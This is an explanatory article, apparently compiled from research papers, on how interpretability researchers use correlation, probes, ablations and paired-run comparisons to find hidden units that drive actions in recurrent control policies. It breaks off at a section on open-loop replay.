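# How mechanistic interpretability identifies causally important hidden units in recurrent control policies

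## What is a recurrent control policy, and when does a hidden unit cause an action?

A recurrent control policy is a neural network that chooses actions from its current observation and an internal state that it carries from one time step to the next. Such networks steer simulated robots, navigate mazes and play video games. The internal state, called the hidden state, is a vector of numbers, and each entry is a hidden unit. A policy may have several hundred units. Training adjusts the connection weights until the actions earn a high reward, but nobody assigns the units roles, so researchers have to find out what each one does after training.

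That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. For a control policy, much of the work is finding the units that drive the actions. Showing that a unit affects behaviour is harder than recording its activity, and it first requires a definition of "cause" that applies to a single unit's value inside a feedback loop.

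### Why a controller needs memory

A controller needs memory when a single observation leaves out something the right action depends on, a condition called partial observability. Ger and Barak (2025) study a small example in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, where a network has to push a mass along a line and bring it to rest at zero. Each step adds the velocity to the position and the push to the velocity, but the network observes only the position.

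Suppose the controller has no memory and pushes back in proportion to the position, with strength k. The mass then swings around the target, and Ger and Barak's equations imply that the swing grows by a factor of √(1 + k) at every step. This factor exceeds 1 for every positive k, so a gentler push only slows the growth. To damp the swing, the controller needs the velocity, which a network can compute by storing the previous position and subtracting it from the current one. During training, Ger and Barak's 100-unit networks first learned to push against the position, which left the system unstable, and stabilised the mass only after they had learned to infer its velocity.

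Researchers disagree about how much of the past a hidden state should hold. On the usual account, it approximates a belief, a probability distribution over the unobserved state given all past observations and actions. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that the policy needs only the part of the belief that determines the best action, which they identify with the rate at which future cost changes as the state changes. But on their stabilisation task, most policies trained on reward alone did not encode that quantity beyond what a linear decoder could already get from the environment's state. Theories of what a policy should store therefore don't reliably predict what a trained policy stores.

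### The recurrent update

At time t the policy receives an observation x(t) and computes

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

a(t) = g(h(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state, f is the recurrent update, and g is the readout, the layers that turn the hidden state into an action a(t). *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the readout also receives the observation directly and may produce probabilities from which the policy draws its action.

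The common architectures differ in f. A vanilla recurrent network multiplies the previous hidden state by one weight matrix and the observation by another, adds the results, and passes each entry of the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained a 512-unit network of this kind to move along a virtual track and stop inside a reward zone.

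A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate value for each hidden unit and blends it with the unit's old value. The closer the update gate, a number between 0 and 1, is to 1, the more the candidate replaces the old value. The reset gate controls how much the old hidden state contributes to the candidate.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors from step to step. The cell state c(t) stores information, with a forget gate that scales down its old contents and an input gate that scales new material. The hidden state h(t) is a squashed copy of the cell state, scaled by an output gate that sets how much of it the rest of the network receives. In the LSTM of *Recurrent Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study of locomotion, the action is a linear function of h(t), not of c(t) directly. Long-term information still seems to travel mainly through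 the cell state. When *h-detach* (2018) randomly blocked the training signal through the cell state, on a task of copying symbols after a delay of 100 steps, the network had not converged after 500 passes through the data, while an ordinary LSTM usually converged in about 150.

An LSTM unit has an entry in both h(t) and c(t), so "silencing unit 12" is ambiguous unless the researcher says which entries they zero and for how long. If they zero only the h(t) entry for a single step, the value stored in c(t) remains, and the output gate can expose it again at the next step.

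A recurrent network can also remember past inputs when its recurrent weights are never trained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left these weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the agent. In one GRU agent, this froze about 788,000 of 1.12 million parameters. The frozen networks still supported recall over hundreds of steps and performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on most tasks. Random units evidently hold information about the past before training has given them any use, so finding information in a unit is poor evidence that the policy relies on it.

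### Closed loop and open-loop replay

A policy normally runs in closed loop, meaning that its actions change the environment and therefore its later observations. One recorded run is called a rollout. In open-loop replay, a researcher instead feeds the policy a fixed sequence of observations, regardless of its actions.

Ger and Barak trained one network in closed loop and an identical one in open loop, where it learned to imitate a teacher's responses to random inputs. When they tested the imitator on the real control task, its error peaked sharply during training and later fell by about four orders of magnitude, whereas its imitation error fell by only about one. Differences in output that seem small on fixed inputs can determine whether the mass settles or flies off. For this reason Ger and Barak, like Li and colleagues, analyse the network and its environment as a single system, whose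 state combines the hidden units with the physical variables.

### The causal effect of a unit

To test whether a unit causes anything, a researcher sets its value by hand while the policy runs. This is an intervention; an ablation is an intervention that removes the unit's normal signal. The causal effect of unit i is the change that follows in some chosen measure of behaviour M:

effect = E[M | do(hᵢ(t) := v)] − E[M]

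The first term is the average of M over rollouts in which the researcher forces unit i to the value v at time t and lets everything else run as usual. The second is the average over ordinary rollouts. The "do" notation comes from causal inference and marks a value as imposed rather than observed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to activations inside networks. Averaging M over recorded moments when the unit already equalled v would give a different quantity, because those moments differ from the rest in many other ways.

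The effect has a definite size only once the researcher has fixed M, t, v and the population of rollouts. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) makes this a general rule for interpretability by treating a causal score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, so that changing either distribution changes the claim.

A hidden unit's measured effect depends on the value it is fixed at and on how the change in action is measured. Suppose the action is a = 0.5h, and h has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 over many rollouts. Fixing h at zero lowers the average action from 1 to 0. Fixing h at its mean leaves the average action at 1, so by that measure the unit has no effect. But the action no longer varies, and its average squared distance from 1 drops from 0.25 to 0. If the unit had been adapting the action to circumstances, fixing it at its mean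 removes that adaptation.

The choice of replacement value is also a practical problem. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested how much simulated robots relied on their LSTM memory by fixing both hidden and cell states at their averages, because zero might be unlike anything in a normal rollout. The ablation slightly affected agents trained in a constant simulator and significantly affected agents trained in a randomly varied one. Hawes and Nolan zeroed units and also multiplied their outputs by factors such as 0.3 and 2.25, which tests the effect of changing a signal's strength as well as removing it. They separately measured reward on trials where a cue marks the reward zone, reward on trials without a cue, and the place where the agent first stops. Measuring the stopping place is useful because an agent can shift it slightly and still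 collect every reward.

Whether a hidden unit appears to cause an action depends on when the researcher intervenes and when they measure behaviour. Li and colleagues briefly disturbed the hidden states of trained policies and found that the states soon returned to their usual path. Measuring behaviour long after such a disturbance would show almost no effect, even if the disturbance had changed the next action. Holding the same unit fixed for the whole rollout may give a different result.

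### Two routes from a unit to an action

A hidden unit can affect the current action directly through the readout, and it can affect later actions through the recurrent weights, which carry its influence into later hidden states.

Suppose a unit keeps nine tenths of its value at each step, h(t) = 0.9h(t−1) + x(t), and the action equals 0.5h(t). If the unit's value is 2 and a researcher sets it to zero for one step, the present action falls by 1. If the observations stay the same, the next action is lower by 0.9, the one after by 0.81, and the tenth later action by about 0.35. If the researcher instead blocks only the connection to the readout for that step, the present action still falls by 1, but the unit keeps its value, so later actions are normal. Blocking only the recurrent connection leaves the present action unchanged but lowers the later ones.

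This separation is clean only in open-loop replay. In closed loop, a changed action alters the next observation, so even an intervention on the readout alone affects later hidden states through the environment.

Hawes and Nolan used replay to isolate each hidden unit's influence through its recurrent connections. They fed their network fixed inputs at constant speed, zeroed one unit's output to the other recurrent units, and left its connections to the readout in place. They then measured how far the point of highest stopping probability moved along the track. They called this distance the unit's displacement score and computed it for every unit. The score measures influence through memory, so a unit that acted only through the readout would score zero, however much the policy depended on it.

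The recurrent route is also one reason a unit's activity can be very different from its effect. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) perturbed many combinations of units in a small recurrent network that predicted a chaotic signal. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, but it contributed heavily to the output because later stages of the network strongly transformed its faint signal. Signals from a policy's units pass through the same kinds of stages, although the network in this study was a predictor and not a controller.

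### Necessary, sufficient and contributing units

"This unit causes the robot to stop" can mean several things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two strongest. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own.

A hidden unit can be necessary for an action without being sufficient, and vice versa. If either of two units can trigger a stop, each is sufficient, given a working readout, but neither is necessary, because the other can also trigger it. This is called redundancy. If the policy stops only when one unit signals the right place and another signals low speed, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

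Most units probably meet neither standard, but a unit still contributes if setting it changes the measure at all, for instance by slightly shifting the average stopping place. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) treats a unit's contribution as the combination of what drives the unit and what the unit drives downstream. A unit that responds strongly to an obstacle contributes nothing if it has no outgoing connections to other units or the readout.

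Researchers often confuse sufficiency with necessity. Joshi and colleagues point out that when changing a set of components changes the output, the experiment shows only that this change is sufficient to shift behaviour on average. Other pathways might do the same. Joshi and colleagues regard necessity as a claim that a particular output would have been different without a particular component, and such a claim requires a model of what stays fixed. This requirement is easier to meet for a policy in a simulator than for a brain, because the network's equations are known and a researcher who saves the starting state and the random seed can rerun the same rollout with one unit altered. The researcher must still choose whether to let the observations respond to the altered actions or to replay the original observations, and the two methods can give different results for the same unit.

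### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence comes from recording hidden units while the policy runs without intervention, and looking for units whose values correlate with an action or a variable such as the distance to a goal. In closed loop, where the policy's actions affect its later inputs, a correlation has at least three possible explanations: the unit drives the action, something in the environment drives both, or earlier actions changed the unit's current input.

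A more selective method is to compare rollouts that differ in one respect, such as the location of the goal, and look for which units' values diverge and when. This rules out many rival explanations, but a unit that registers the difference without affecting the action will diverge along with the units that do affect it.

In an intervention, the researcher sets the unit's value and measures what happens, which directly estimates the first term of the definition. The result holds for the values, times and rollouts tested. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. Papers commonly used causal verbs to describe the success of a probe, a small model that predicts a variable from hidden activity.

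## What does correlation between a unit's activity and behaviour show?

Most searches for important hidden units start with recordings of unit activity, because one batch of rollouts provides the value of every unit at every step, whereas an ablation study needs new rollouts for each unit it tests. Pearson correlation, regression, mutual information and probes can detect different relationships in these recordings, but none of them can show what the policy would have done if a unit had taken another value.

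### Correlation and tuning curves

The Pearson correlation between a unit h and an action a is

r = cov(h, a) / (σₕ σₐ)

where cov(h, a) is the average product of their deviations from their means, and σₕ and σₐ are their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end when the recorded points lie exactly on a sloping line. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the scale, so an action equal to 0.001h and an action equal to 10h both give r = 1. A ranking by r therefore orders units by how consistently they follow the action, and leaves out how much the action varies with them.

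Pearson correlation can also miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose one unit of a navigation agent is active only near the middle of a track. Its correlation with position is about zero, although position completely determines its value. A researcher can reveal the relationship with a tuning curve, by dividing the track into short stretches and plotting the unit's average value in each. A unit whose curve peaks at one moment of a delay is called a time cell, but that peak doesn't show what removing the unit would do.

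A unit with a clear tuning curve is not necessarily important. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews ablation experiments on image classifiers in which a unit's selectivity for one class of image had little relation to the accuracy lost when researchers removed the unit. Hawes and Nolan examined a similar question in a recurrent policy by comparing each unit's correlation with location to its displacement score.

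### Regressing actions on units

Regression fits all the units at once:

a(t) = w₁h₁(t) + … + wₙhₙ(t) + b + error

The weight wᵢ estimates how much the action differs between moments that differ in unit i's activity but not in the other units' activity. This improves on Pearson correlation because a unit that correlates with the action only because it correlates with another recorded unit can get a weight near zero. If the policy's readout is linear and the units vary independently enough, the regression recovers the readout weights. But a researcher who has the network can look those weights up, and they measure only each unit's direct effect on the action.

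Regression cannot identify which unit drives the action when units carry the same signal. If h₁ and h₂ are always equal and the action is h₁, then the weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, splits the weight equally, so h₂ gets as much weight as h₁ even though it may have no effect on the action.

### Mutual information

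Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information I(X; Y) between a unit's activity X and a behaviour Y is zero only if X and Y are independent, so it detects relationships of any shape. To calculate it, the researcher must estimate the joint distribution of X and Y, which takes a lot of data. Because I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X), it can't show which quantity influences the other.

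Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, linked single units to behaviours in small GRU, LSTM and other policies. They had no list of behaviours in advance, so they trained decision trees to predict each unit's value from the robot's physical state. Each path through a tree is a set of conditions, such as a range of joint angles and speeds, and was treated as a candidate behaviour. For each behaviour, they found the two units with the most information about it and measured the gap between those two amounts as a fraction of the behaviour's entropy, with a correction for overlapping behaviours. In simulated locomotion, the average gap was 0.18 for the GRU and 0.15 for the LSTM. Gaps of that size could mean that several units share a behaviour, or that no unit follows it closely.

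In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one unit's activity rose and fell with the phases of the gait. Another unit's activity peaked when a foot touched down early or the body began to flip forward. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest monitoring such units to detect failures. Correlation is enough for this, because a warning signal only has to appear at the right time, whether or not the unit helps to cause the failure.

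### Policy Dissection: from matching to stimulation

Walking robots repeat their movements, so recordings of them have characteristic frequencies. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used those frequencies to match units to movements. The controllers were feed-forward networks, which carry no hidden state, but the matching step needs only recordings and would work on recurrent units too.

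They ran a trained controller for five rollouts and recorded every unit's activity along with movement attributes such as speed and yaw rate (the rate of turning). They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and computed the strength of each frequency in each window, which gives a spectrogram. For each attribute, they picked the unit whose spectrogram had the smallest sum of squared differences from the attribute's.

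A spectrogram of this kind discards phase, so a unit that peaks when the robot is slowest can match speed as well as one that peaks when it is fastest. To recover the direction, Li, Peng and colleagues took the average phase difference p at the dominant frequency and computed

ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

The correlation ρ is 1 if the unit and the attribute rise and fall together and −1 if they are half a cycle apart. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, ρ is 0 and gives no direction for changing the unit's output. The unit's output was then overwritten with v = cρ, where a person or an automatic controller chose the strength c.

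All the evidence before the overwriting is correlational. Overwriting the unit's value is an intervention that tests whether the unit causes turning. If the unit merely accompanies turning, forcing its value should not turn the robot.

In many cases the robot did turn. Li, Peng and colleagues trained a driving controller in light traffic and tested it on 20 unseen maps with more cars and scattered obstacles. Alone, it reached its destination in 75% of runs, with an average collision cost of 3.37. When people could press keys that overwrote the matched units, success rose to 95% and the collision cost fell to 0.05, with key presses on about 2.6 steps per run. A four-legged robot that could not see its surroundings travelled 6.6 units of distance through a field of obstacles by itself and 16.9 with human help. A robot trained there with vision travelled 18.6. To make Cassie, a two-legged robot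 trained only to move forward, do a back-flip, the researchers activated units matched to height, pitch and knee force together.

These results are good evidence that the chosen units can steer the machine. They are weaker evidence for the matching rule, since a skilled person decided when to intervene and the strength was often tuned by trial and error. To isolate the rule, a researcher would overwrite poorly matched units in the same way and compare the movements. Steering also doesn't show that a unit normally controls the movement, because a strong artificial value may produce a turn that the controller usually produces through other units.

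### Probes

A linear probe predicts a variable y from the whole hidden state:

ŷ(t) = wᵀh(t) + b

A linear probe combines many units, so it can reveal information that no single unit carries clearly. A researcher fits the probe on some rollouts and tests it on others. If it predicts a variable well on the test rollouts, the hidden state contains that variable in a form that a linear readout could use. The probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the policy's actual readout uses the variable.

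*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) demonstrated this on a small transformer, a network that processes a sequence without carrying a hidden state from step to step. The transformer predicted the symbols emitted by a process with three hidden states, so the variable it should track was known exactly: the probability of each state given the symbols so far. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered those probabilities with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, while a ridge probe's error was about forty times larger.

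Emneby and colleagues then shifted the network's activity along each probe's directions, by an amount that should have changed the probabilities in a known way, and compared the resulting output with the correct one. The intervention error was 0.002 for the ridge probe and 0.21 for the more accurate probe, and edits based on the more accurate probe had almost no effect on the output.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weight. If the researcher breaks the activity into uncorrelated directions, each a weighted combination of units, the probe's weight on a direction is

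w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the variable, n is the number of samples and λ is the ridge penalty. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. A direction that hardly varies then gets a huge weight from a tiny covariance, whether or not anything downstream depends on it. In the transformer, one direction with almost no variance held about 92% of the accurate probe's squared weight.

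Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the inert probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues recommend using intervention results to choose λ, so their preferred probe is no longer purely correlational. The formula does not depend on the architecture, so probes of recurrent policies can have the same problem.

### Do hidden states track a belief about the unseen world?

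Researchers have used probes and mutual information to ask whether a policy's memory approximates a belief about the unobserved state. After action a and observation o, the correct belief changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The belief contains everything from the past that the best action could depend on, so it is a natural thing to look for.

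Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) published an early study of arbitrary partially observed tasks, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action, and measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief during training. In one task, the agent sees a cue, walks down a corridor of length 50, and must turn the way the cue indicated. The belief in this task contains at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

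Only one of those 6.67 bits concerns the side of the treasure, while the rest give the agent's position in the corridor. Position helps a network predict discounted reward, but an agent that only had to turn correctly could do so with far less information. Information and reward both rise during training, so some of the correlation between them (0.82 in this task) may reflect only training time.

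Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that followed random walks and had no bearing on reward. During training, the network's information about the relevant variables rose and its information about the irrelevant ones fell. Random storage of the past would not produce that pattern, so the result partly answers the finding that frozen, untrained recurrent weights also preserve the past. But with four irrelevant variables, the GRU still held more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because random walks are so unpredictable. The number of bits a network stores about a variable is clearly not a measure of how much the network uses it.

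Work from 2026 has clarified which networks could track a belief. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote Bayes' rule for the logarithm of the unnormalised belief. If every state has exactly one successor and no two states share one, the rule becomes

w(t) = P w(t−1) + log-likelihood of the new observation

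where P only reorders the entries. A linear recurrent network with one unit per state can compute this exactly. If the world departs from its fixed course with a small probability ε, a similar network that gradually discounts old evidence can keep its long-run rate of misidentifying the state to the order of ε log(1/ε), which is also the order of the best possible filter.

In a small game on a ring of 12 positions, Zhao and colleagues gave some policies a hand-built memory of this kind and let others learn theirs. The policies with the best hand-built memories earned more reward than those with learned memories, even when the learned memory had 256 units instead of 12. Simple recurrent networks can therefore hold a belief and benefit from it, but training on reward does not necessarily produce one as good.

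Leeftink and colleagues used reward to train recurrent policies to stabilise a two-variable system from noisy observations of one variable. They then fitted ridge probes from the policies' 64-unit hidden states to the full physical state. R², the share of variance that the probe explains on held-out trajectories, was 0.81 for an LSTM, 0.93 for a GRU and 0.96 for S6, whose update is linear in the hidden state. The hidden states evidently contain a good estimate of the unseen variable. A full belief would also include how uncertain that estimate is.

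The GRU has a high R² of 0.87 for the value gradient, the rate of change in future cost that a policy is argued to need, but a linear prediction from the true state also scores 0.87. Any probing study needs a comparison like this, because a variable that is easy to compute from another will seem to be stored wherever the other one is.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports a similar dependence on training in agents that learn to adapt across many related tasks. When agents chose between two uncertain rewards, adding modules trained to predict brought the learned state closer to the optimal belief than a standard agent's. The comparison mapped learned states to beliefs and beliefs to learned states. The second mapping matters because a probe that only maps states to beliefs can succeed even when the hidden state also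 holds much other information.

Trained policies often hold a good deal of information about the unseen world, and training seems to favour the parts that affect reward. The policies' actions plausibly depend on this information, since a policy with no memory of the cue could not turn correctly. But the measurements concern whole hidden states, so they do not identify which units or directions the actions depend on.

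### A policy with three units

A policy small enough to check by hand shows how far activity and effect can come apart. A cue x = +1 or −1, each equally likely, appears at step 0, and x is 0 at every later step. The units start at zero and follow these rules:

A(t) = A(t−1) + x(t)

B(t) = A(t−1) + x(t)

C(t) = 1

action(t) = sign(A(t) × C(t))

If the product is zero, the policy chooses at random. The correct action is the one that matches the cue.

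Suppose the cue is +1. At step 0, A = 0 + 1 = 1 and B = 0 + 1 = 1. At step 1, A = 1 + 0 = 1, and B copies the previous A, so it is also 1. Both units then stay at 1, and the action is always +1. With a cue of −1, A, B and the action are always −1. A and B are therefore equal at every step of every rollout, but only A has outgoing connections.

The table compares the recordings with the results of holding one unit at a new value throughout the rollout.

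| Unit | Correlation with action | Mutual information with action | Correct after zeroing | Correct after fixing at its mean | Correct after reversing its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 1 | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | undefined | 0 bits | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Every correlational method gives units A and B the same score. Regression can't separate them, since any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and a probe can decode the cue equally well from either unit. More data would not help, because A and B have the same activity at every recorded moment.

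C is the opposite case, because it affects the choice but correlation does not detect it. C is constant, so its correlation with the choice is undefined (zero divided by zero) and its mutual information with the choice is zero. Yet zeroing C reduces the choice to chance, and reversing its sign makes every choice wrong. Fixing C at its mean has no effect, because C is always at its mean. Even if C varied between 0.5 and 1.5, recordings would not reveal its role, because the variation would not change the sign of A × C.

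Intervening at a single step distinguishes A from C. Zeroing A only at step 3 erases the cue, so the actions at that step and every later step are random. After zeroing C only at step 3, the policy recovers at step 4. A therefore stores the cue, and C gates its effect on the action. The average action would not show these effects, because it is zero before and after each intervention.

### How the same errors arise in trained policies

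One common reason a unit's activity correlates with behaviour it doesn't cause is shared input. If an obstacle sensor drives the brakes through some units and also drives an unrelated unit, that unit's activity will closely track braking. Recording more units can help a statistical model attribute the correlation to the shared input, a step called explaining away, but Das and Fiete (2020) showed in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* that this often fails. Even sophisticated methods, given unlimited data from every cell in a simulated circuit, tended to infer connections between cells that were strongly correlated but unconnected.

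Das and Fiete kept the wiring pattern the same and varied its strength. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the false connections appeared when recurrent weights were strong, the regime in which a circuit can hold a memory. They arose because the model used for inference didn't match the circuit's true dynamics, a mismatch that is hard to avoid in practice. Researchers can inspect an artificial policy's wiring directly, but they face the same difficulty if they infer a unit's influence on behaviour from activity alone, and a policy with memory is likely to have strong recurrent weights. Das and Fiete suggested using a suppressive input to push the circuit far from its usual activity before recording, which is itself a kind of intervention.

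Shared history has a similar effect. Units A and B are correlated because both derive from the same past value, and in a large recurrent network most units depend on overlapping parts of the past. Slow trends add to the problem, because a unit that ramps up during each rollout will correlate with the speed of any robot that accelerates from rest, and a thousand consecutive steps provide far fewer than a thousand independent comparisons. In work on brain recordings, *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (2026) traces errors in estimated tuning and coupling to unrecorded activity that persists over time, with larger errors where coupling is stronger. In a simulator, the researcher can record everything, which removes this source of error but not the mismatch that Das and Fiete describe.

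Some activity does not affect behaviour because the readout does not use it. In Zhao and colleagues' exact belief filter, the units drift downwards as evidence accumulates, so their activity correlates with elapsed time. If the readout converts the units' values to probabilities with the softmax function, any amount common to all the units cancels, so the shared drift cannot affect the action. When Zhao and colleagues passed the raw values to the policy instead, the drift made training slow and unstable. Recordings of the units alone could not distinguish these two cases.

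Like C, a constant gate can influence behaviour without correlating with it. If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.99 throughout a rollout, it correlates with nothing, but it preserves about 61% of a stored value over 50 steps. At 0.9, it would preserve about 0.5%. Fakhar and colleagues found a milder example, a nearly silent unit that contributed heavily to their network's output.

Good control can also remove the correlation a researcher is looking for. If wind pushes a robot by an amount d, a unit h equals d, and the action pushes back by h, then the tilt is d − h = 0 at all times and the unit has no correlation with it. But setting the unit to zero makes the tilt equal d.

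## How does comparing trajectories reveal which units matter?

Recordings of ordinary rollouts can't show whether a hidden unit drives an action or is only correlated with it. A researcher can learn more by running the same policy twice from the same starting point, changing one thing in the second run, and finding where the two runs diverge. What this comparison shows about a hidden unit depends on whether the researcher changed an observation or the unit itself, and on whether the policy's altered actions could affect its later observations.

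### The paired-run procedure

The researcher saves everything that determines the rest of the rollout: the physical state of the environment, the policy's hidden state (including the cell state, in an LSTM) and the state of the random number generators. They let one run continue undisturbed, then restore the saved state and run the policy again with one change at a chosen step. For every hidden unit, action and environment variable, they note the first step at which the two runs differ by more than a small threshold.

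Even with the same random seed, runs with and without a change to a unit can differ for reasons unrelated to that unit. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one stream. If changing the unit makes the simulator draw one extra number, perhaps to place a new obstacle, every later draw shifts, and the two runs get different gusts of wind. Researchers can avoid this by giving the policy and the environment separate streams, or by fixing the draws for each step in advance. Two control runs with no change should match exactly.

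The three-unit policy from the previous section shows what the procedure finds. Unit A stores a cue of +1 or −1, B copies A's previous value, and C multiplies A to give the action. The table lists the first step at which each quantity differs from its value in a run with a cue of +1.

| Change | A | B | C | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is −1 instead of +1 at step 0 | 0 | 0 | never | 0 |
| Reverse A's sign at step 3 only | 3 | 4 | never | 3 |
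| Reverse B's sign at step 3 only | never | 3 | never | never |
| Reverse C's sign at step 3 only | never | never | 3 | 3 |

### Changing an observation

When the cue changes, the activations of units A and B both diverge from their original trajectories at the same time. Comparing the trajectories therefore shows that both units respond to the cue, but not that only A affects the action.

The comparison rules out some units. A unit that has the same value in both runs, up to and including the step where the actions first differ, cannot have carried the difference to that action. It may still have been necessary, as C is, because a unit can scale or gate a signal that differs between the runs even if its own value does not. If the policy picks from a few discrete actions, the researcher should compare the action probabilities, which may shift long before the chosen action does.

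Once the two copies of the policy act differently, they start receiving different observations, which makes the comparison much harder to interpret. *Saliency as causality*, an undated draft about game-playing agents, gives the example of an agent that turns on a light by pressing a switch. The light activates the agent's visual units, although no connection runs from its action to those units. The draft calls this route "external memory". A unit that diverges only after the first changed action may therefore be responding to that action's consequences. The informative period runs from the changed observation to the first changed action, and it may last a single step.

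Hawes and Nolan used a short comparison of this kind on their track-running network. Starting from a shared hidden state, they changed the speed input for one step and followed the activity representing the agent's location. The location estimate overshot or undershot by an amount that depended on where the agent was, then was correct again at the next step. Something in the network was correcting the error, but they could not identify it by changing the speed input alone.

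The recurrent weights can be split into as many patterns of connectivity as the network has units, ordered by strength. The two strongest patterns carried most of the location signal, but deleting all the others just before the correcting step kept the estimate from returning to its expected value. Matching the full network's accuracy took more than 224 patterns. The correction evidently depends on many weak patterns spread over the whole network, so a search for a few "error-correcting units" would probably have failed.

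### Changing a unit

If two runs differ only in one unit's value, every later difference is an effect of that change. In the table, reversing A changes the action immediately, while reversing B never changes it.

The timing of the change also shows how the unit affects the action. If the action changes at the step of the intervention, the unit acts through the readout. If that action stays the same and a later one changes, the effect must have passed through the recurrent weights, because an unchanged action leaves the environment unchanged too. Reversing A also alters B one step later, which shows that A connects to B.

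Researchers usually need to compare many pairs of trajectories, started from varied situations, because a unit that makes a robot brake for obstacles would seem useless on an empty road.

### How fast the runs separate

The first point of divergence leaves out whether a difference grows or dies away. Li and colleagues measure this with the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, which is the average logarithmic growth rate of the gap between two runs. They start a "shadow" run with a tiny disturbance at step t and measure its distance δ from the undisturbed run at every step, counting both the hidden state and the environment's state:

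λ(t, K) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ log [ δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k) ], summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

If λ is negative, the runs converge; if it is positive, they separate exponentially; and if it is near zero, the gap stays about the same size. (Dividing by K − 1 instead of K makes almost no difference over the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues used.) If a gap grows from 0.0001 to 1 over 50 steps, λ is about 0.19.

Each gap except the first and last appears once above a division line and once below it, so the sum collapses:

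λ(t, K) = log [ δ(t+K) / δ(t) ] / (K − 1)

The indicator therefore depends only on the first and last gaps. If a disturbance sends a robot on a long detour before it rejoins its old path, λ can be as negative as if the robot had never left the path. Anyone looking for influential units should plot the gap at every step as well.

λ was mostly negative in trained policies and positive in randomly initialised networks. This held for GRUs in mazes and the video game Jumper, and for Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, in Jumper. Bossfight and Bigfish were exceptions. In these games, enemies, projectiles or fish keep moving whatever the agent does, and disturbed hidden states sometimes took far longer to settle.

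Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in simulated walking and running. They disturbed the physical state by 0.0001 and estimated how fast the disturbance grew over 1,000 steps for controllers trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. The SAC and TD3 controllers had no recurrent memory, while Dreamer V3 uses a recurrent model of the environment. The growth rate was positive for all three algorithms on every walker and cheetah task. It was zero when no controller was acting, so the sensitivity came from the controllers. In one case, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a clearly different run after 50 steps.

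The two results don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues measured policies that had settled into repeating the same maze or game level and that chose among a few discrete actions. A tiny disturbance often leaves a discrete choice unchanged, but it immediately changes a continuous torque.

Ranking units by how far apart the runs end up is unreliable in both cases. In a walker with a positive λ, nudging an unimportant unit can eventually produce a completely different sequence of steps if the nudge affects the action at all. The researcher therefore has to look at early divergence, or average a measure such as reward over many runs and compare the result with the effect of random disturbances of the same size. In a policy with a negative λ, the effect of disturbing even an important unit once may have disappeared if the researcher measures late.

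The indicator doesn't measure importance either. If a researcher reverses A in the three-unit policy, every later action is wrong, but λ is close to zero over a long run because the gap stops growing after one step. Li and colleagues also disturbed all the hidden units at once, so their values describe whole policies and can't be used to rank the units within one.

### Feedback can hide the damage

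Both runs so far have been in closed loop. Open-loop replay, which feeds the altered policy the observations from the undisturbed run, can give a sharply different result even in a very simple system.

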